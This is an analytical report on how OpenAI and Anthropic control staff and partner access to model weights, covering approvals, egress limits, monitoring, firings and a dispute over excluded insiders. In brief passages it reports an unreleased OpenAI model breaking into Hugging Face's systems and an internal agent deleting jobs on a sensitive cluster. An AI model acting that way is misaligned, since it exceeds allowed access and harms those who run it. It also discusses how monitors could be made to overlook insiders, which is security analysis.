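In the May post, OpenAI's clearest statement of current practice was about AI for cyber defence. The company wrote that it used its models to analyse security records too numerous and sensitive for human analysts to go through. In principle, a model could check logs that nobody reads and flag, for example, a researcher who had opened the weights of five projects she didn't work on. OpenAI didn't specify whether the records included its own employees' access to weights.

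## OpenAI's insider-risk practices since mid-2024

OpenAI does not appear to have published another account of staff access as detailed as the one from June 2024. Later information comes from its policy documents, which are brief on the subject, from former employees, and from reporters citing unnamed sources.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They cited one person with knowledge of the situation and could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, gave his own account in a podcast interview that June. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the interview.

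He said he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, this made the company's leadership very unhappy, and human resources gave him an official warning.

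OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later, after he had shared a different document, about preparedness, safety and security measures, with some outside researchers. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, but he argued that the company had already made a similar timeline public. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning.

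OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. In July 2024, a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. The two sides disagree on whether the memo played a part. Neither the memo nor any written reasons from OpenAI appear to be public, so outsiders can't settle the question.

The memo is also weak evidence about the controls OpenAI described in June 2024, because Aschenbrenner wrote it months earlier. OpenAI might have added some of those controls in the meantime, perhaps because of his complaint.

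### The insider-risk team

Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that OpenAI had an insider-threat programme at the end of 2024. In 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it had an insider-risk team, but only because The Information asked about dismissals from it. Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the team was responsible for keeping proprietary information, including model weights, from outsiders. OpenAI confirmed dismissing some members and said it needed the changes to deal with a wider set of threats as it grew.

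That explanation could mean that OpenAI was replacing generalists with specialists, or that it was cutting staff and presenting the cuts favorably. It would help to know the team's size before and after the dismissals, and whether OpenAI hired replacements. Without that information, the dismissals and the explanation are equally weak evidence of whether OpenAI's monitoring of insiders got worse or better.

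In August 2026, Engadget reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had denied that the company disbanded its Preparedness team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). That team, which is separate from the one discussed above, studies dangerous capabilities in models, such as hacking, and does not investigate employees.

### Project secrecy, fingerprints and offline systems

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. Several unnamed people close to the company told the newspaper about stricter controls on sensitive information and enhanced vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

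The main change for researchers was "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they have specific clearance for. The Decoder gives the example of o1, codenamed Strawberry, which the people working on it could discuss only with colleagues who had access to the project. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, so it was already using tenting for at least one project well before the report.

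Tenting applies least privilege to knowledge as well as files. An engineer who has never heard of a project is unlikely to request its weights, and a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service would have to find someone cleared to know about it. But people with clearance still need access to do their work, and the reports do not specify how many of them can copy weights. Secrecy may also make approvals harder to check, because fewer colleagues know enough about a project to notice an unusual request.

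According to Futurism, OpenAI also installed fingerprint scanners and security airlocks around its offices. These mainly stop people from entering with a borrowed badge, and would do little about an employee who is authorized to be there.

The third measure was to keep internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection to the internet. According to The Decoder, this was meant to prevent unauthorised leaks of weights. It may be how employees saw the deny-by-default egress control that OpenAI described in June 2024, or it may be a stricter arrangement, closer to the May 2024 proposal to run the most sensitive work entirely offline. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes computers that never connect to the internet, which would fit the stricter reading, but The Decoder's version allows exceptions.

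Several outlets linked the changes to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose January 2025 model had allegedly learned from ChatGPT's answers. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the effort began in 2024 and that the DeepSeek release accelerated it. The connection is loose, since anyone with an account can collect ChatGPT's answers and staff vetting would not prevent that. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to a specific breach and was "investing heavily" in security and privacy. OpenAI did not publish the measures itself, so reports of them depend on the Financial Times's unnamed sources.

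### What the Preparedness Framework requires

The most detailed rules OpenAI has published since 2024 are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in April 2025. The framework sets security controls for models with "High" capability, meaning models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. For example, a model with this capability could help a novice create a known biological weapon.

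The controls are meant to protect against internal as well as external adversaries. For High models, OpenAI requires least privilege and separation of duties, in which no one person controls all of a sensitive task. Staff must log in from a company-managed device with more than one form of identification. OpenAI also requires access logs, regular reviews of who has access, and audits by outside firms.

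The framework is weaker on approvals than the multi-party rule in the June 2024 account. Under the framework, access to models "may require additional approvals", so OpenAI could let a single manager approve access to the weights of a High model and still comply. OpenAI may still follow the stricter rule, since a company can set a minimum standard below its actual practice, but the framework doesn't confirm this.

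The framework is a little firmer on changes to critical infrastructure, which "should undergo multi-person approval and review". But it doesn't define critical infrastructure, so it is still unclear, as it was in 2024, whether the rule covers training data and graders.

The controls appear in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards that OpenAI says are not definitive. However, OpenAI introduces the security list with "We will require", so it is reasonable to read the list as a commitment about High models, though not as a report on what was in place in April 2025. One requirement is to publish summaries of audit findings and key metrics from time to time. These summaries could include the number of people who can copy weights, but OpenAI did not promise any particular figure.

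Version 2 of the framework still appears to be the latest. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Partners or staff?

OpenAI makes a broader promise about personnel in *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, a short, undated document on its programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments. The company promises "explicit and continuous oversight over all personnel" with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and says that "No individual or entity" will gain such access without its direct approval.

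In context, "all personnel" seems to refer mainly to people outside OpenAI, such as the staff of a partner company that runs a data centre abroad, although read literally it includes OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI wrote the document to explain how it would keep its models safe in these partnerships, and "entity" is an odd word for an employee. The promise of direct approval also matters only for outsiders. If a partner's technician needs OpenAI's permission, the partner can't admit him by itself. But an OpenAI researcher whose manager approves her request already has OpenAI's approval, whether or not a second person reviewed it.

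The passage therefore covers OpenAI's staff but adds no specific limit on them. It is more useful for partly filling a gap in the 2024 account, which did not explain what kept the staff of outside infrastructure companies away from the weights. OpenAI said what it will do about this but not how.

### Limits on models in August 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 18 August 2026, describes how OpenAI then secured its research environments. OpenAI required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, cut higher-risk work off from the internet, and expanded automated monitoring of models during training and testing.

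These measures mainly restrict what a model can reach. A sandbox, or isolated space for running code, may stop a model from connecting to another company's servers, but an engineer with permission to read the weights can still copy them from storage. A monitor that checks a model's actions for signs of data theft won't necessarily detect an employee stealing data by hand.

OpenAI said it had reconfigured its environment to "reduce standing privileges", which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. It did not specify whether employees or software services held these permissions. If employees held some of them, the change would bring OpenAI closer to the temporary access it described in 2024. OpenAI also said it was improving the collection and monitoring of security logs, which could help investigators trace a person's actions as well as a model's.

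The statement leaves unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rules. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have "Critical" capability in hacking, the level above High. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra and let some continue under the strictest of the new requirements, but none of the requirements it described set out who at the company could copy or change Astra's weights.

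### Leak investigations in 2026

OpenAI reportedly uses its own models to investigate employees. In February 2026, The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the security team feeds news stories about the company's internal affairs into a custom version of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, this version can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

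The method starts from a news story, so it is poorly suited to investigating theft of model weights, which a thief would have good reason to keep secret. It can narrow the list of suspects after a leak, but access to a file does not prove that someone leaked it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) notes that The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, but that OpenAI did not confirm the names. The Journal's unnamed sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers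 accused of sharing confidential company information*.

The three published a letter a week later. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

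In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three fired employees allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI had not disclosed the specific violations by 9 October, so outsiders could not compare the conduct with the policies.

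Jasmine Wang's account is the most relevant to access controls. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Forlini, she said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. If she is right, she kept a permission she no longer needed, which an automatic expiry date would have prevented. This suggests that OpenAI had not made all sensitive access temporary, though a case about email doesn't show that permissions to read model weights also remain in place too long.

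### How much of the 2024 account is current

The best evidence of OpenAI's current controls is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which the company published on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The table compares the main claims from June 2024 with the latest public statement on each.

| Control in the June 2024 account | Latest statement | Confirmed as current? |
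|---|---|---|
| Multi-party approval for access to stored weights | May 2026: an example of the access controls on unreleased weights | Mostly |
| Outgoing connections blocked unless approved | May 2026: restricted by default where models run | Mostly |
| Detection of suspicious activity | May 2026: internal monitoring for anomalous activity, listed under insider threats | Yes, and more clearly aimed at insiders |
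| Tests by outsiders | May 2026: external assessments, including attempted break-ins | Yes, in general terms |
| Multi-party approval for infrastructure changes | April 2025: changes to critical infrastructure "should" have it | Partly |
| Permissions that expire | May 2026: regular reviews of interface access, but no mention of expiry | No |
| AccessManager and GPT-4's role suggestions | No mention in the May 2026 framework | No |

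OpenAI introduces multi-party approval with "e.g." in a list that also includes detailed logging. This wording supports the claim that OpenAI still uses multi-party approval for unreleased weights, but not that every request requires it.

In the 2026 framework, OpenAI also states that it screens and trains both employees and contractors, and that it monitors for anomalous activity to identify insider risks early. Under Wang and colleagues' criteria, this would probably have earned OpenAI the point it missed for insider-threat detection.

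Most of the confirmations come from OpenAI itself. It reports outside audits under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two general information-security standards that also apply to companies that don't train models. A SOC 2 Type II audit tests whether controls worked over a period of time, but OpenAI did not specify whether the auditors examined approvals for access to weights.

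## Anthropic's controls on access to model weights

Anthropic has described approval by a second person in four documents since 2023. It first recommended the control to the whole industry, then published a plan for its own version, and in May 2025 said the control was in place. It has disclosed much less about the exceptions to this control.

### From advice to a control in place

In its July 2023 post, Anthropic urged every AI lab to use two-party control and said that it was still implementing the method itself. It compared the arrangement to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. Food producers, medical manufacturers and financial companies already followed similar rules, and Anthropic thought that even new labs without a large company's resources could adopt it. It also suggested that governments could require the AI companies they buy from to use it.

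Anthropic set out its plan for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards for more dangerous models, on 15 October 2024. The plan appears on the page that records changes to the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Employees who wanted access to weights would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Their access would be temporary and carry as few permissions as possible. Anthropic also planned to require review of production code, because someone who can change the software on the machines that hold the weights might be able to copy them without requesting access.

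Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding. It also said many of the measures were already in place but didn't say which, so the approval rule may or may not have been in effect in October 2024.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes second-person approval as a control already in place. Any employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically. These controls closely match the plan from seven months earlier. The description is slightly more specific than OpenAI's 2024 account, which covered multi-party approval and expiry but not when the approval takes place.

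The approval rule was one of more than 100 new controls, some of which Anthropic described. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. A design review can show that a rule is well designed, but not whether staff follow it. Anthropic also wrote that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but didn't say whether any of these applied to the approval rule.

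The fourth document is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. Its appendix on weight security lists ten "notable security controls", including a requirement that another employee approve requests for "model weights and other sensitive resources". Anthropic again presents this as a control already in place. The description is shorter than the one from 2025 and doesn't repeat that permissions expire, but this is weak evidence of a change because Anthropic gave each control only a sentence or two.

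The description of the approval rule ends with a footnote from which Anthropic redacted content "for public safety considerations". None of the other nine controls has a redacted footnote. The missing text might describe an emergency bypass, name systems that the rule doesn't cover yet, or give harmless detail about the software that handles requests. Anthropic could have said whether the footnote limits the rule, without revealing how, which would have made the redaction much easier to interpret.

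### Standing access and the reach of the rule

In 2023, Anthropic recommended a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems, but three years later its own systems did not fully match that design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from 31 August, describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. Among other things, the effort reduced the number of human and software accounts with standing access to machines holding weights or customer data. Some accounts therefore still had this access almost a year after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and some probably still do, since Anthropic wrote of reducing their number rather than eliminating them.

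This doesn't necessarily contradict the approval rule. Some of the accounts may have had access only to customer data. Automated accounts may need permanent access, because a server has to load the weights whenever it restarts, even if nobody is available to approve. More worryingly, Anthropic may distinguish between access to weights and access to a machine that contains them. An engineer who administers such a machine might be able to copy the files without making a request that a second employee would see. Anthropic did not publish the number of human accounts with standing access before or after the change, and that number would be more useful for assessing insider risk than another description of the rule.

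The approval rule that Anthropic reported in 2025 covers access to weights, so it is also narrower than the 2023 advice, which covered every system used to build and run frontier models. Anthropic separately required additional reviews of some code changes in the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, and it used Claude to help review routine changes. By August 2026, it had automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. These measures help to protect integrity, but they are weaker than requiring a second person to approve every change to a training run. The reviews are more relevant than the approval rule to the risk that an employee secretly adds something to the training data, but Anthropic has described them in less detail.

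Claude also runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff are potential insiders. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that outside partners must have equivalent controls, including protections against insider threats and approval of access to model deployments. Anthropic did not report whether each partner met this requirement.

### The other controls on the February list

Anthropic presents most of the ten controls as defences against someone who has stolen an employee's password or taken over their laptop. It doesn't claim that the controls would stop a sophisticated insider, its term for someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Several of the controls would still hinder such an insider.

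A researcher who has a colleague's approval to use a model's weights might decide to steal them. She couldn't log in from her home computer, because only approved devices that Anthropic manages can connect to the systems that hold weights. On her work laptop, she could run only software that the company had approved in advance. This control is mainly a defence against malware, but it would also stop her from installing a tool for moving large files discreetly. It wouldn't stop her from misusing an approved program, such as a web browser.

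Users of accounts with special privileges in Anthropic's cloud systems must confirm their identity by logging in again every hour, so a hacker who hijacks a researcher's session soon loses it. The requirement would hardly slow the researcher herself, because she can log in again with her own security key. Her approval to access the weights has a separate time limit, after which she must show that she still needs them. Anthropic has not disclosed how long an approval lasts.

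The storage restrictions are more of an obstacle. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' rules to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. If the researcher tried to copy the files to a personal cloud account, the system should block the transfer, even though she has permission to read them. She would have to avoid cloud storage, for example by sending the data directly to a computer elsewhere.

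Central monitoring might catch an employee while she is trying to steal model weights. Anthropic collects logs from across its infrastructure in one place, where software searches them for unusual patterns. This helps because one system might record only that she opened the weights, and another only that her laptop was sending a lot of data, and either could be innocent on its own. But if she loads weights every day for her job, opening them again won't look unusual, and she may know roughly what activity the software treats as normal for her.

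Anthropic's 2024 plan included honeypots, which are decoys that can help catch a thief because no honest employee has reason to open them. The plan gave fake model weights as an example. In 2025, Anthropic listed honeypots among its measures but didn't specify whether they included fake weights. Decoys are most useful against someone who is searching for something to steal, and a researcher who already knows where the real files are may never touch them.

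Three other controls on the list are hardware security keys, separation between networks, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These offer strong protection against a remote attacker with a stolen password but very little against an employee working in the office.

### How long a theft would take

The tenth control limits how fast data can leave. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it described this control as more unusual than the rest, most of which followed established practice at other companies. The limit works because model weights are very large, while a customer's answer is a few kilobytes of text. A connection can therefore be far too slow for stealing a model but still fast enough for much ordinary work.

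If a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, copying them takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. The second row of the table follows RAND's advice to assume that a thief can compress the weights to a tenth of their size.

| Amount copied | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
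| 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |

These figures are only illustrative. Anthropic has not published its limits, and it has described the size of its weights only as "multi-terabyte".

The limit on transfer speed helps by giving the security team time to notice a transfer and cut it off, so its value depends on how quickly the team responds. If nobody looks at the traffic for three weeks, the thief gets the whole model even at the lower speed. If an alert goes off on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the thief already has the compressed copy. An insider could also send the data more slowly than the limit requires to try to blend in with normal traffic. At 1 megabit per second, 200 gigabytes would take about 18.5 days, and the security team would have to spot a much fainter signal.

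In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". It expected them to eventually become low enough that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, implying that they were not yet that low. It also reported that setting the limits required it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect problems. That seems plausible, since recognising unusual traffic requires knowing what usual traffic looks like. By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the word "preliminary", but claimed only that the limits make a theft "more time-consuming and detectable".

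The August post describes a second kind of egress control: Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI described a similar setup in its research environment in 2024 but did not mention a bandwidth limit.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, and its list of controls on weights seems unchanged since February. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger who went through the relevant appendix describes the same ten controls.

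In February, Anthropic redacted one footnote, on approval by a second employee. According to ai.rud.is, it later redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, without identifying which six. The increase could mean that Anthropic had found more weaknesses, or that it had become more willing to acknowledge weaknesses it already knew about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the policy changes since the previous report, so a change in how the company handles redactions may partly explain the increase. Either way, readers of the public version have reason to assume that more than half of the controls have some limitation, but they can't tell whether the approval rule is one of them.

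ai.rud.is also summarises Anthropic's reasons for expecting weight security to get harder. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers are getting more capable. A third reason bears directly on insiders. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse Claude through an ordinary account or to train a rival model on its answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The same logic would make an employee with access more valuable to anyone willing to pay a bribe.

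The 31 August post, published two weeks later, described the most concrete changes, although most of that work predated the summer. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. This suggests that Anthropic did not think the controls in its February report were enough for the models it was about to have.

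### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic set its most ambitious target for monitoring insiders in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep complete central records of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders. It describes this as moving towards an "eyes on everything" state.

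This goal goes beyond the central monitoring on the February list. Security logs typically record events such as logins and data transfers. Records of AI development could also show who added a file to the training data, who changed how a grader scores answers, and which run produced a particular model. Anthropic wants these records partly to make sure that neither insiders nor outside attackers have manipulated its training. Limits on moving weights would not stop someone from poisoning the data, but a complete record might show what happened.

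Anthropic counts its own AI models, as well as its human staff, as potential insiders. This is sensible because models now do much of the work that the records would cover, but it complicates the design of the monitoring. If Claude reads the records, anyone who can alter that copy of Claude or its instructions might be able to make it overlook what they do. Anthropic would need to protect that copy at least as carefully as the systems it monitors.

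Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use was still incomplete in 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the August report describes a case in which an employee's AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored, and Anthropic learned that an agent had misbehaved only because the agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had expanded its monitoring to cover most other internal use of frontier models as agents. This is progress, but the monitoring covers what AI agents do, so it might not detect a person who copies files by hand.

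### The roadmap in October 2026

Anthropic last updated its goals on 19 October 2026. The table shows the ones that bear most on insiders and the security of weights.

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Still listed, with no progress entry |
| "Leveling up across the board", a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still listed; Anthropic added data-centre and platform security |
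| Prototype of a research environment under extreme security | 30 September 2026, for the first phase | Broadly achieved, according to Anthropic |
| Prototype that ties a model's outputs to particular weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, according to Anthropic |

Ten weeks before the deadline for "eyes on everything", Anthropic had not reported whether it was on schedule. The goal's wording and date were the same as in the version published in May. The goal is also not listed under *Previous goals*, where Anthropic moves goals that it has completed or meaningfully changed. Anthropic's update log mostly records goals that it has finished or revised, so the lack of an update doesn't mean that work has stalled. But because the goal uses the phrase "moving toward", it will be hard to show in January that Anthropic has missed the target unless the company explains how much of its development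 work the records cover.

The second prototype checks that a model's answers come from the weights Anthropic intended to run, so it could expose an employee who had secretly swapped or modified a model. Anthropic now signs all of its internal model traffic as part of this work, and the system has caught one harmless glitch. The check wouldn't detect a backdoor that someone had trained into the approved weights, because the answers would still come from those weights.

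The first prototype tests what research would be like on isolated networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". An insider on an isolated network could not send weights over the internet and would have to carry them out of the building. This makes physical security much more important, but Anthropic said it had focused on other work instead of that part of the prototype. On the same day, it added the physical security of data centres to its July 2027 goal.

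In February 2026, Anthropic listed several candidates for its most experimental security projects, including two aimed more directly at employees. One was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. The other was a trial in which everyone, including researchers, would use models through an interface and never handle the raw weights, much as Nevo had proposed in 2024. By April, Anthropic had chosen the two prototypes instead. It may be pursuing either idea elsewhere, and its 2024 plan already included research tools "without direct access to model weights".

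## Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that the new safeguards had to stop. Until then, its safety framework had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", presumably skilled employees whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" that amended a footnote.

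To meet ASL-3, Anthropic has to be "highly protected" against attempts to steal weights by most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. The footnote excludes sophisticated and state-compromised employees from this list. Anthropic's controls still apply to these employees, but the company can declare that it meets ASL-3 even if the controls wouldn't stop them.

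Anthropic argued that ASL-3 models did not warrant protection against either group. One capability that triggers ASL-3 is helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic thought this danger depends on many people getting a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft would hardly change the total risk. The other trigger is the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher. For that capability, Anthropic worried more about the model sabotaging the company from inside than about anyone stealing it.

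The timing suggests a less generous explanation, that Anthropic changed the standard to avoid failing it. If a model needed ASL-3 and Anthropic could not meet the standard, the policy required equally strong interim measures or, failing that, tougher steps such as deleting the weights. Anthropic made it less likely that it would have to take such measures by excluding the insiders hardest to defend against a week before it launched Claude Opus 4. It did not say whether it could have met the earlier wording, so there is no direct evidence of this motive. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi argued in 2026 that AI companies change their rules too easily, especially in response to "a pending event". He was writing about capability thresholds, but the point applies here too.

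### Sorting four people

Anthropic classifies insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. The word "sophisticated" is therefore misleading, since a new researcher who knows little about security may qualify.

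A recruiter who never works with the machines that run Claude is a basic insider, so she is in scope. If a foreign intelligence service pays her to steal the weights, she becomes state-compromised and falls out of scope, although her access is the same. The phrase "can request" is also unclear. If any employee can submit a request, even the recruiter is a sophisticated insider, though Anthropic presumably means people who have some chance of approval.

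Anthropic clearly intends a researcher who can request access to weights to count as a sophisticated insider, but she also fits the definition of a basic insider on days when she has no active permission. This overlap is probably a drafting slip, but it shows how broad the exclusion is. Making access temporary doesn't bring anyone back into scope, because everyone who can request access counts as sophisticated.

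An infrastructure administrator with a permanent account on the machines that run Claude is also a sophisticated insider. An administrator who manages the approval system or the network is harder to classify. He might be able to grant himself access or raise a transfer limit, but neither system necessarily "processes" weights, so on a literal reading he could be a basic insider. He may still be more dangerous than most of the researchers whom Anthropic excludes.

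A cloud provider's data-centre manager is the hardest of the four to classify. He has physical access to machines that process weights, so if he counts as an insider, he is probably a sophisticated one and out of scope. But the footnote qualifies the words "internal employees", and he works for another company, so it may not cover him. Elsewhere in the standard, Anthropic promised to document how its models would meet the criteria in a partner's environment, which suggests it treated partners separately from its own staff.

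The chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decides how to interpret any unintentionally ambiguous passage in it. Anthropic said it would aim to clarify such passages in the next update.

### The dispute over cloud providers

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in a post there that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. His argument runs as follows:

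1. Anthropic committed to being highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many ordinary data centres, so weights covered by ASL-3 must be on machines there.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access to those machines, for example by having someone alter the access logs.
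4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
5. None of the exclusions applies. The team would not work for a state or need a novel attack, and its members would not be insiders, because they don't work for Anthropic.

Habryka inferred where the weights were stored from the many regions in which Amazon and Google offered Claude, and from Microsoft's announcement that it would offer Claude too. This is reasonable evidence, but his claim that a team could extract the weights is less well supported. He based it partly on a paper in which Anthropic had described how to protect a model even from people who control the hardware. He took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's cloud providers did not yet follow all of that advice.

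He did not think such a theft was likely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The low odds don't refute his argument, because ASL-3 is a claim about which attackers Anthropic can withstand, regardless of how likely they are to try.

Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to all environments where it deployed models, including the cloud. Habryka asked whether this meant a cloud provider could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the 14 May change addressed the concern.

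The other reply came from someone Habryka calls "Holden", almost certainly Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-wrote an Anthropic report on misaligned models (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes his leading role in developing the next version of the policy. He wrote that the threat was out of scope and that the changelog for version 2.2 made this clear. He thought "insider" naturally covered people with authorised access who work for other organisations, and cited a US government definition. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. At this level of capability, he was mainly concerned about individuals or small groups of terrorists, and he did not think theft by a cloud provider would add much to that risk.

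Habryka responded that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, he and others had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but he estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's reading. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to weights. He had thought of sophisticated insiders as people with that authorisation, and after asking around he was still not sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead.

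This concession created a problem for Anthropic under either definition of a sophisticated insider. If the term covers only people with authorised access to the weights, it does not cover a data-centre manager who just looks after the machines, so Anthropic has to be able to stop him and any espionage team he helps. If it covers anyone with access to the machines, Anthropic can exclude him from the threats it must stop, but it also excludes many other people whom it does not employ and may not be able to vet. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorised access would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he was not personally confident of this.

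Another commenter argued that standing next to a server does not give anyone access to its data. Amazon designed Nitro, the system beneath its cloud servers, so that none of its staff can reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would give them access. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. NCC Group's review is probably the best technical evidence in the exchange, but it covers only one of the three providers.

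Habryka's reading fits the wording of the policy better, since the footnote is about internal employees. But Anthropic violated the policy only if a provider's staff could have extracted the weights, and nobody in the exchange showed that they could. The policy already required Anthropic to document how each partner's environment meets the standard, and publishing a summary could help settle the question.

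### How Anthropic restated the exclusion in 2026

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer on this point. But in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. It again listed corporate espionage among the threats it protects against, but did not specify whether this includes espionage by a company that hosts Claude.

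In February 2026, Anthropic gave a different reason for the exclusion. It had argued in 2025 that its models did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders, but it now wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The two reasons may both be true, but under the first, the exclusion should end once a theft by an insider could do enough harm, while under the second, it could continue however dangerous the models become.

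In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic wrote that developers would probably need stronger security for models that could significantly help expert teams develop new biological or chemical weapons. It recommended protection roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which is one level above the lowest that covers insiders. Anthropic judged in February that its own models had not reached this capability threshold, but described the risk as substantially uncertain.

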